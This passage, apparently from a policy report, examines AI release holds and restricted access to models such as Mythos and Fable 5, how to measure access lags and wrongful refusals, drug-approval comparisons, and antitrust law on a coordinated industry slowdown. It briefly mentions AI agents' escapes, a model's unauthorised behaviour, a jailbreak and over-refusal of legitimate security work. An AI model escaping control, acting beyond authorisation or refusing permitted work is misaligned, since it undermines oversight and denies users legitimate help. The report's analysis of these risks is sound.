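| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI | No public release | OpenAI released Astra 6.2 by late November |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | Staged launch | Selected users | Depends on when training ended | Another Gemini model, Neon, was in use by late November |
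| New Anthropic models, November | Misuse classifiers were too weak | Anthropic, with limits on internal use of one model | Open-ended | Older models stayed on sale |

Mowshowitz mentions both Astra 6.2 and Gemini Neon in his Thanksgiving newsletter. OpenAI's customers waited about two months for Astra 6.2. An evaluator could give 6.1 and 6.2 the same tests to see whether OpenAI fixed the problems in 6.1 before releasing 6.2. If the same faults remain, customers gained nothing from the wait.

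The public never got Mythos Preview. Fable 5 offered similar general ability, but when its filters detected a dangerous topic, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. So the public waited about four months for Mythos-level coding and was still waiting for Mythos-level hacking. An evaluator should therefore track which capabilities people can use, because this isn't clear from the names of the models they have access to.

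Anthropic's November hold is unusual because the company also limited internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Those limits could slow its researchers a little, though Amodei did not say how much. Customers could still buy Anthropic's existing models, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had recently updated both Mythos and Fable.

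### Early access for defenders

The argument for giving defenders access first is that they gain more from a head start, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to fix them all. Fixing widely used software also protects people who never had access to the model. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

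Mozilla has paid engineers, but volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that other products rely on, and they could not keep up with the reports. Anthropic said in its May update on Project Glasswing that it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counted 97 fixes for 1,596 findings of every severity (6%). Both figures are early, since maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thinks it missed some fixes. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches.

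A longer head start would help these maintainers, but money to pay for more maintainers might help as much, because someone still has to check the patches a model drafts. At launch, however, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. In August, it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, also in credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

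The head start was also shorter than Anthropic expected. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Constantin reports that by October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. The April partners had therefore had about six months to prepare, and those who joined in June had had about four.

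Giving more defenders access to a model protects more software but raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each organisation has a 0.1% chance a month of letting an outsider reach the model. The chance of at least one leak in a month is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 18% with 200. Tech Trenches claims that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If so, the restriction failed to stop at least one group, though it kept out most potential attackers.

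### Who chooses the early users

Even people who accept this argument may not want the developer to choose the defenders. Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, were both launch partners. JPMorganChase could search its systems with a model that most other banks could not use. A security company with early access can learn to use the model, and win customers with it, months before its competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* raises antitrust objections to the arrangement and cites ProMarket's argument that AI companies have a record of exaggerating risks to justify restricting access.

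The charge of exaggeration looks weak for Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute found that it was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks, and Mozilla's fixes are real. The complaint about favouritism is harder to dismiss. Anthropic says that a successful attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting partners on that basis is a sensible way to protect the public, but it will nearly always lead to large organisations, so a list chosen purely for safety could look much like one chosen to please important customers.

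An evaluator of privileged access can ask who benefits from each partner's work. Everyone who uses Linux gets the fix when the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, while a bank that repairs its own payment system helps its own customers but not those of other banks. The case for privileged access is therefore strongest for software that many organisations share. A developer could also publish its selection rules, let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company and forbid partners to use the model for anything except defence. Anthropic suggests that an independent body might eventually run projects of this kind.

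Letting a government decide who gets access can create other problems. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by turning both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger and seemed to concern a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws other public models could find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

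Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the danger as small, but nationality is still a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The order covered a British engineer at an American hospital and would not have covered an American criminal. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Such a process would at least let outsiders see the evidence.

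### Who waits longest

In October, Anthropic replaced much of its informal selection with published rules. The *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, each with looser cyber filters than the last. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access allows authorised attacks on an organisation's systems. The target for these decisions is two weeks, but high demand has made them slower. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids. It has no target decision time, and the US government helps to review each application.

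Independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. They have to show government identification, and the free version of Claude does not qualify. They may look for flaws and report them, but even a skilled independent researcher who develops attacks to show how serious a flaw is cannot get the next level of access. This is a loss because independent researchers have no employer to please and may look where companies don't.

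Small firms can get Red Team Access, but new ones may struggle to qualify. A testing firm without recognised proof of its work, such as public credit for a recent discovery, must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of a recent job. Start-ups that sell security software can't yet offer a product that lets customers send their own requests to the less restricted model, because Anthropic isn't accepting applications for such products. A large company could use the same model internally in the meantime.

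People in other countries depend on decisions they cannot vote on. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. A hospital outside those countries would have had to wait. Even foreign customers who have access may now hesitate to rely on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of their AI users.

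Users of open-weight models keep the models they have already downloaded, and no developer can refuse their requests. But they have to wait for new capabilities until a follower releases an open model that has them. For exploiting software flaws, the wait was about eight months, from the first Mythos models to GLM-5.3. Once an open model catches up, researchers whom Anthropic turns away can use it instead, but criminals can too, so the restriction hinders honest users less and gives the public less protection.

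### Measuring the loss

An evaluator should calculate the access lag separately for each group and kind of task. For Mythos-class models, the lags from February were roughly as follows.

| Group | Start of access | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | By 7 April | Up to two months |
| Organisations added to Glasswing | June, after security checks | Four months or more |
| General public, with cyber filters | June | Four months |
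| Verified individuals, with weaker filters | 6 October, after approval | Eight months |

The average wait must include applicants who are still waiting. Otherwise, a programme that rejected or ignored every difficult application could report a very short lag. Suppose 100 firms apply, 60 get access after an average of 14 days, and the other 40 have heard nothing for 60 days. The average wait across all 100 firms is already at least 32 days.

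A second measure is the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions when it launched, but this includes sessions in which they were right to trigger. The rate may also differ widely between professions. Suppose 500 of 10,000 sessions trigger the safeguards, including 150 of the 200 sessions that are legitimate security work. Security workers would then lose the new model's help in three quarters of their legitimate sessions, although the overall rate is only 5%.

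To measure wrongful refusals, an evaluator could collect legitimate requests from doctors, programmers and security workers, and give the same set to each version of a model. Professionals should also review a sample of real refusals. The number of refusals alone can mislead because users stop asking for things they expect the model to refuse. Fable 5 passed such requests to an older model, so users lost the difference between the two models' answers, which may be nothing for a simple question.

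The third measure is the benefit that people missed. If n people in a group wait t months, and the new model would have been worth v dollars a month more to each of them than their best alternative, the group loses

n × t × v

If n people each wait t months for access, the total delay is n × t user-months. The following values are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a three-month hold affects a million people, but security teams get access after two weeks.

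| Group | People | Wait | User-months | Extra value per month | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 900,000 | 3 months | 2,700,000 | $2 | $5.4 million |
| Programmers | 95,000 | 3 months | 285,000 | $100 | $28.5 million |
| Medical researchers | 4,000 | 3 months | 12,000 | $2,000 | $24 million |
| Security workers | 1,000 | Half a month | 500 | $5,000 | $2.5 million |

In total, users wait about three million user-months and lose about $60 million. Casual users account for 90% of the waiting but only 9% of the loss, while medical researchers account for 0.4% of the waiting and 40% of the loss. Giving the researchers access after two weeks, as the security workers have, would save $20 million, a third of the total loss. If the security workers had waited the full three months, they would have lost $15 million instead of $2.5 million.

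User-months also differ in ways that are hard to value. A programmer who gets a tool in June instead of March may do the same work later, but a June release is too late to help a hospital avoid an attack in April. Some user-months have negative value because the user would have been an attacker. Others have little value because an existing model is almost as good. When Fable 5 went offline for 19 days in June, Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had had access to it. Even if there were only 200 million users, the outage would have cut about 125 million user-months of access, but all of those users could still use Anthropic's older models.

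The calculation also assumes that everyone would have started on the first day. Suppose use would have grown steadily from zero to a million people over six months, and a better model would then have replaced this one. Without a hold, people would have used the model for three million user-months. With a three-month hold that did not delay the replacement, they would use it for only 750,000, a loss of 2.25 million. The loss would be larger if the hold delayed both models equally, because users would also wait for the second one.

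### Evidence from drug approval

Drug regulation is the closest comparison that economists have studied for decades. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. American law already required evidence of safety, and a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had used that requirement to keep thalidomide off the market. Congress also ended a rule under which applications took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time.

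In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the pre-1962 relationship between market size and the number of new drugs to predict how many would have arrived without the amendments. He predicted roughly 40 a year for the rest of the decade, but only about 16 a year arrived. He found little sign that the missing drugs would have been especially ineffective. After subtracting what patients saved by not buying ineffective drugs, he estimated that the amendments harmed them about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

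Peltzman's baseline is open to the same doubts as a baseline for AI. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. He also inferred the value of drugs from their sales, although doctors often could not tell how well a drug worked. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins challenged his estimates in a 1975 comment.

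Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to solve the baseline problem by comparing the United States with Britain. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, rather than raising it sixfold. Britain also tightened its rules after thalidomide, so the comparison may understate the effect of regulation.

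Researchers later studied the effects of faster reviews. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, so on these figures faster review was clearly worthwhile.

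Deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe, though. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is very wide because withdrawals are rare, and FDA staff disputed the data. Still, an AI testing agency with a 90-day limit could have the same problem. An evaluator should check whether the agency approves many models in the last few days before the limit and whether those models later cause more incidents than others.

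The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A drug stays the same after its trials, whereas a developer can change a model or its filters every week, so old test results may no longer apply. The patient who takes a drug bears most of the risk, but a cyberattack carried out with a model may harm people who never used it. A developer can also use an unreleased model to build the next one faster, so a release hold can widen its private lead, while a company can't use an unapproved drug this way.

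Delay also affects drugs and AI models differently. A year is a modest part of the life of a drug that doctors prescribe for decades, while four months may be most of a model's time at the frontier. But a patient with no other treatment can die waiting, whereas most people waiting for a new model already have one that is nearly as good. Peltzman's percentage is therefore little help in estimating what users would lose from an AI release hold, but his method, which compares the products that arrived with those predicted by a written baseline, would work for both.

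## How competition law treats an agreement to slow down

The legality of an AI slowdown depends heavily on who decides it, as it does with drug delays. The FDA can delay every company's drugs because Congress gave it that power, but drug companies would probably break competition law if they agreed among themselves to hold back their products for just as long.

### Who decides to slow down

The main American law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890. It bans contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and since 1911 courts have read it as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 doesn't cover decisions a company makes by itself, so Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its six-week delay if it made the decision alone. Section 2 applies to single companies, but only to those that have a monopoly, or come close to one, and use unfair means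 to get or keep it.

Announcing a decision can still create legal risk if the announcement invites rivals to do the same. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the truck rental company U-Haul of inviting a competitor, Budget, to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. U-Haul settled, although the FTC did not claim that Budget had accepted.

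Competitors may ask the government for a rule, even one that would hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961 in *Noerr*, a case about railroads campaigning for laws against truckers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, and predicts accusations that he wants to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Under *Noerr*, that motive would not make the request illegal. But if companies asked Congress for a 90-day waiting period and agreed to observe one until Congress voted, *Noerr* would protect the request but not the agreement.

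If a law binds every developer, obeying it is not an agreement between them. Official encouragement gives weaker protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said government officials had known about and approved their plan to prop up petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The White House accord does not limit how fast anyone develops models, and under that ruling President Trump's support for the accord would not protect a side agreement about pace.

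### How a court would examine an agreement

A court would first ask whether the companies had an agreement, which need not be written but must commit them to a common plan. Two companies have not agreed if each slows down because it is worried by its own agents' escapes. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that make an agreement plausible before the case can proceed, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Their case is stronger if the behaviour would make little sense for a company acting alone, such as giving up sales without knowing that rivals would do the same.

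The court would then choose which test to apply. Some agreements between competitors are automatically illegal ("illegal per se") because they nearly always harm customers. The standard examples are price fixing, bid rigging and dividing up customers. Agreements to restrict output usually count too, unless they are part of a useful joint project. When an agreement is illegal per se, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it harmed competition, and the defendants can't argue that it was reasonable.

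Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three main steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harmed competition in some market.
2. The defendants show that it also had a benefit for competition, such as a better product.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

Some courts then weigh any remaining harm against the benefit.

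Courts would probably treat the four kinds of policy differently if companies adopted them by private agreement. A compute cap looks most like a restriction on output, and a release hold controls when customers can buy new products, so courts are most likely to rule these two automatically illegal. A waiting period restricts how companies do research. A safeguard condition resembles a product safety standard, which courts usually judge under the more lenient rule of reason. Judges are reluctant to call an unfamiliar arrangement automatically illegal, so they might apply the rule of reason to any of the four.

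Suppose four developers with 80% of paid subscriptions agree to hold every new model for 90 days before release, and a court applies the rule of reason. The plaintiffs would point to the developers' combined share and to improvements that reached subscribers late. The developers might reply that customers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and that the hold gives customers a safer product. The plaintiffs would ask why each company couldn't test its own models until they were ready and let an outsider publish the results. The developers would struggle to answer, because a fixed hold also delays models that are ready after 30 days.

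### The class action against four developers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California who say the companies made their agreement publicly.

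*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals. They say it began with the July letter in which employees mentioned strong competitive pressure against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs claim a loss because paid subscriptions are worth less if models improve more slowly than they would under competition.

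The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They don't argue that AI is safe, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control safety.

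To win, the plaintiffs would first have to prove that the companies agreed to slow down. Altman promised to match only Amodei's commitment on embedded evaluators, which would not necessarily slow any company. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* quotes Altman saying that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence." The plaintiffs can argue that he was accepting Amodei's plan, but the statement could equally mean that OpenAI would improve its own safety measures.

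Public statements can support such a claim. In 2015, passengers sued the largest US airlines, accusing them of agreeing to limit the number of seats, partly by telling investors about the need for "capacity discipline". A federal judge let the case proceed in 2016, and American and Southwest later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing. The passengers also had several years of data on flights and fares, whereas the AI subscribers sued within a week of the alleged agreement.

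Anthropic's share prospectus could help either side. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as saying that the company will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will do the rest of "pacing the frontier" only if the whole industry does. The plaintiffs could argue that slowing down therefore made commercial sense only with an agreement. Anthropic could answer that if it was still waiting for the industry in October, nobody had agreed to slow down in September. Anthropic's own six-week delay complicates both arguments.

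To win damages, the plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement had harmed them, which would require the same kind of baseline that any other evaluator needs. OpenAI's training pauses followed security failures and might have happened without any agreement. Google announced a new frontier model less than three weeks after the alleged agreement, though it might have planned a better model or an earlier announcement. Even if the plaintiffs couldn't prove a loss, they could get a court order to stop the agreement if it was illegal and threatened to harm them.

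Even a small overcharge per subscriber could be expensive for the companies. Suppose an agreement made subscribers pay 5% more than they otherwise would have for the same quality. On a $20 monthly subscription, the overcharge would be about 95 cents. For 50 million subscribers over six months, that comes to about $286 million, which antitrust law would triple to about $857 million. Any one company could owe the whole tripled sum, minus what others had paid to settle, and could not make the others contribute.

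SpaceXAI is the only defendant whose defence had been reported by mid-November. It tried to separate itself from the case by invoking arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides a dispute, usually for one customer at a time. On 27 October the plaintiffs urged the judge to refuse, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had denied the request. Neither the request nor the ruling deals with whether an agreement existed or was illegal.

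In a related case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft for allegedly making OpenAI rely solely on Microsoft's cloud computing. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. The slowdown plaintiffs' claim may not have the same weaknesses, because they are suing their suppliers, whereas the ChatGPT users complained about a restriction on their supplier.

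In another lawsuit, which seeks the opposite result, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court on 12 November to stop the same four companies and Meta from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* says the nonprofits rely on the state's unfair competition law and accuse the companies of endangering public health. If a judge ordered all five companies to stop, obeying the order would not be an agreement between them.

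### Whether safety can justify a restraint

The most important American precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped members from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that an exception for dangerous products would largely repeal the law.

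The subscribers suing the AI companies rely on the same idea. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them as arguing that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". A company that defended a private agreement by saying the AI race must slow down would be making nearly the same argument that failed for the engineers.

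The decision could allow some safety rules. The court accepted that a profession's ethical standards might regulate and promote competition, and companies often set product standards together. AI developers could argue that a shared test helps customers compare models and leaves each company free to pass as soon as it can. Their case is weaker if the benefit goes mainly to people who aren't their customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Economists would see this as a good reason for regulation, because competition doesn't make companies pay for harm to outsiders. But under the engineers' precedent, Congress would have to decide whether to limit competition for that reason.

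The closest American case about an agreement to slow down technology ended without a ruling. In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing on pollution controls, including by agreeing to install new devices only on a common date. The defendants settled that autumn without admitting wrongdoing, and the settlement forbade them from agreeing to delay pollution-control devices.

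The carmakers were accused of delaying a safeguard, exhaust controls, while AI developers would delay a dangerous product to allow time for safeguards to be developed. This makes an AI slowdown easier to defend in principle, but a common schedule could still weaken the incentive to build safeguards. If every company has to wait 90 days, none gains a sales advantage by making its model safe in 30. According to the government's case, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but found they could fit them to the 1966 models after the state approved devices from independent manufacturers in 1964.

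### European law

European Union law covers agreements that affect competition in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union mentions agreements that limit or control "technical development", which describes an agreement to slow AI quite well.

The European Commission applied this provision to carmakers in 2021. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They exchanged information about tank sizes and how far cars could drive between refills, and agreed not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a common design for the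 AdBlue filler neck.

For AI companies, a shared format for reporting incidents might be the equivalent of the filler neck. An agreement not to build better safeguards than the law required would resemble the illegal part of the carmakers' scheme.

European law offers an exemption that American law lacks. Under Article 101(3), companies may keep a restrictive agreement if they prove that it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, contains no unnecessary restrictions and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement by washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient machines. It counted the benefit to society of lower pollution, which it estimated at more than seven times the extra cost of buying more efficient ones.

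An AI agreement would be harder to exempt because its benefit is harder to calculate than a washing machine's electricity use. In the earlier illustration, six weeks of safety work lowered a 5% risk of catastrophe to 4.87%. Users would share that benefit with everyone else, and it could be worth far more to them than getting a subscription upgrade on time. But the companies would have to support the figure with evidence and explain why they could not do the same work without agreeing to slow down. A safeguard condition would probably fit the exemption better than a fixed release hold because a company could proceed once its safeguards were ready.

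### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei recognised the legal problem in his first essay. He wrote that the American government need not join talks between developers but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

Accounts differ on how narrow an antitrust exemption AI companies are seeking. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for talks about postponing rival products would need many more safeguards against abuse than the few needed for talks about a dangerous software flaw.

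OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law allows competitors to coordinate against catastrophic risks. They cited an earlier statement by the antitrust agencies that companies may share cybersecurity information.

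Amodei and Altman may both be right, but about different activities. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government. The act could cover joint work on monitoring agents. But it generally does not protect an agreement that restricts the members' other research, so it would not cover companies' promises to slow their own work on capabilities.

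Only Congress could reliably protect joint limits on pace from antitrust suits. The Justice Department or the FTC could say it did not intend to sue, but subscribers still could. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that some senators had tried to pass an exemption as part of the defense bill.

The request has met opposition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption while lobbying for regulations that could keep out challengers. Aidan Gomez, another co-founder of Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. These objections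 apply more strongly to an exemption that lets the leading companies set limits for companies excluded from the talks than to one that only lets them warn each other about a flaw.

Senator Josh Hawley opposes any exemption from competition law. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he says no to the companies writing the regulations and "no to them colluding any further." He would make companies liable for recklessly designing AI agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. Liability would give every developer a reason to be careful without requiring them to coordinate. But a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the largest catastrophes.

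In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. They instead propose carefully structured safety talks between companies until Washington provides real leadership. This fits the experts' view that companies can discuss many dangers under existing law. Their proposal would leave joint limits on pace to the government, which may be slow to act or may oppose any slowdown, as President Trump does.

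The companies also lack official guidance. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened a public inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and took comments until May, but aicentral reported that summer that they had not issued new guidelines. In September, the experts relied on an older statement about cybersecurity, which suggests that there was still no replacement.

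Even the old guidelines would probably not have protected an agreement between the four companies in the class action. The guidelines gave some assurance to collaborations with at most 20% of the market, or to research collaborations that faced at least three comparable independent rivals. Agreements that were automatically illegal got no such assurance. The International Center for Law and Economics has proposed a 25% threshold for research collaborations. The leading developers' combined market share would probably exceed that too.

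### What to look for in a joint safety arrangement

An evaluator can't decide whether an arrangement is legal, but the answers to four questions show how much it threatens competition.

| Question | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| What information do the companies share? | Security flaws, incidents and test methods | Release dates, prices, training schedules and compute budgets |
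| Who sets the limits? | A regulator, or an open standards body that leading companies don't control | The leading companies, in private |
| Who is excluded? | Only companies that fail published criteria | Followers or developers of open-weight models |
| When does it end? | On a fixed date, unless someone independent renews it | When the members choose |

Unlike information about a vulnerability, which helps rivals protect customers, a launch schedule helps them avoid competing. If outsiders need to know about schedules, companies could give their schedules to an independent body that publishes only combined figures. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages in health care if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, none of which contributed more than a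 quarter. Four AI companies would be too few to meet that standard, and each could subtract its own figures and make a good guess about the others.

Even an open standards body can be used to exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a private fire safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust immunity for lobbying governments did not cover this. An industry-funded AI standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would face the same danger if the leading developers could outvote those behind them. An evaluator should record who voted for each limit and whether the limit excluded a competing product that was just as safe.

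The antitrust objection to Project Glasswing is about sharing information and excluding rivals. aicentral notes that members share sensitive technical information as well as early access, and cites a ProMarket argument that this could violate Section 1. But a company may usually choose its own customers. The objection would be much stronger if partners had agreed to keep out a rival or had exchanged business plans. Google deserves particular attention because it is a partner and investor that also sells a competing model. An evaluator should check who could veto new members and whether Google's Gemini staff saw anything commercially useful.

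An agreement can also exclude foreign developers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which compared the proposed agreement to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. China has a commercial and political interest in that criticism. There may be good security reasons to withhold details of an unfixed flaw from a foreign developer, but they don't apply to a test that anyone could use to check for dangerous behaviour.

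The Defense Production Act is a useful model for putting a time limit on an agreement to slow down. It lets the US president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must find that no less restrictive agreement would serve the purpose, and each agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five years would be a very long time in AI, so an agreement to slow down might last six months and end automatically unless an independent body found that the extra time was still reducing risk.

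## Weighing risk reduction against the losses

An agreement can be legal and still do more harm than good, and setting an end date doesn't settle whether to renew it. Evaluators have to compare results in different units, such as percentage points of risk, numbers of developers, dollars and months of waiting. They could convert everything into money, require a minimum result on one criterion before considering the others, or keep the criteria separate. The choice of method can change whether a policy passes.

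### Three ways to reach a verdict

Regulators routinely put a money value on lower risk. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* gives the example of airbags, which a 1990s federal law required in all new American cars and which add several hundred dollars to the price. If an airbag cost $400 and lowered the owner's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, buyers would pay $4 million for each life saved. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so the airbag would be worth its price. To evaluate a slowdown the same way, an evaluator would multiply the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause, then subtract the policy's costs.

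Economists and budget officials tend to prefer this method because it lets them compare a slowdown with other ways to spend the money. But a single total doesn't show who gained and who lost. If subscribers lose $1 billion to higher prices and developers gain the same amount, the total doesn't change. The total can also make a guess about probability look as reliable as a sales figure.

People who think no gain could offset an unacceptable danger usually prefer a minimum standard. NPR reports that Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants a negotiated freeze with China until both governments can ensure that leading AI cannot escape human control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and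 colleagues (2026) want developers to aim for "good enough" instead of the maximum, within resource caps. They come from post-growth economics, whose proponents doubt that economic growth should be a goal.

A minimum standard can lead to odd decisions near the threshold. Under a rule that the chance of catastrophe must not exceed 1%, a free policy that cut it from 20% to 1.1% would fail, while one that cost $1 trillion and cut it from 1.1% to 0.9% would pass. Someone also has to choose which criterion comes first, and a small developer might insist that the number of companies near the frontier must not fall, whatever happens to risk.

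Regulators can combine a fixed limit with a weighing of costs. American nuclear rules have set maximum radiation doses and also required operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Power Magazine reports that officials want to replace ALARA with explicit numerical limits because it led to excessive caution and subjective expectations at very low doses. Companies could make the same complaint about a law requiring them to make AI as safe as reasonably possible.

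Legislators who answer to several groups may prefer a table with a column for each criterion. The table shows losses that a single total would hide, but readers can apply their own weights without stating them. Giving each criterion an equal column can also make a slightly higher subscription price look as important as a catastrophe. The table identifies a best policy by itself only when one policy is at least as good as the others in every column, which is rare. An evaluator could publish the table with a break-even figure and leave elected officials to set any minimum standard.

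### A break-even example

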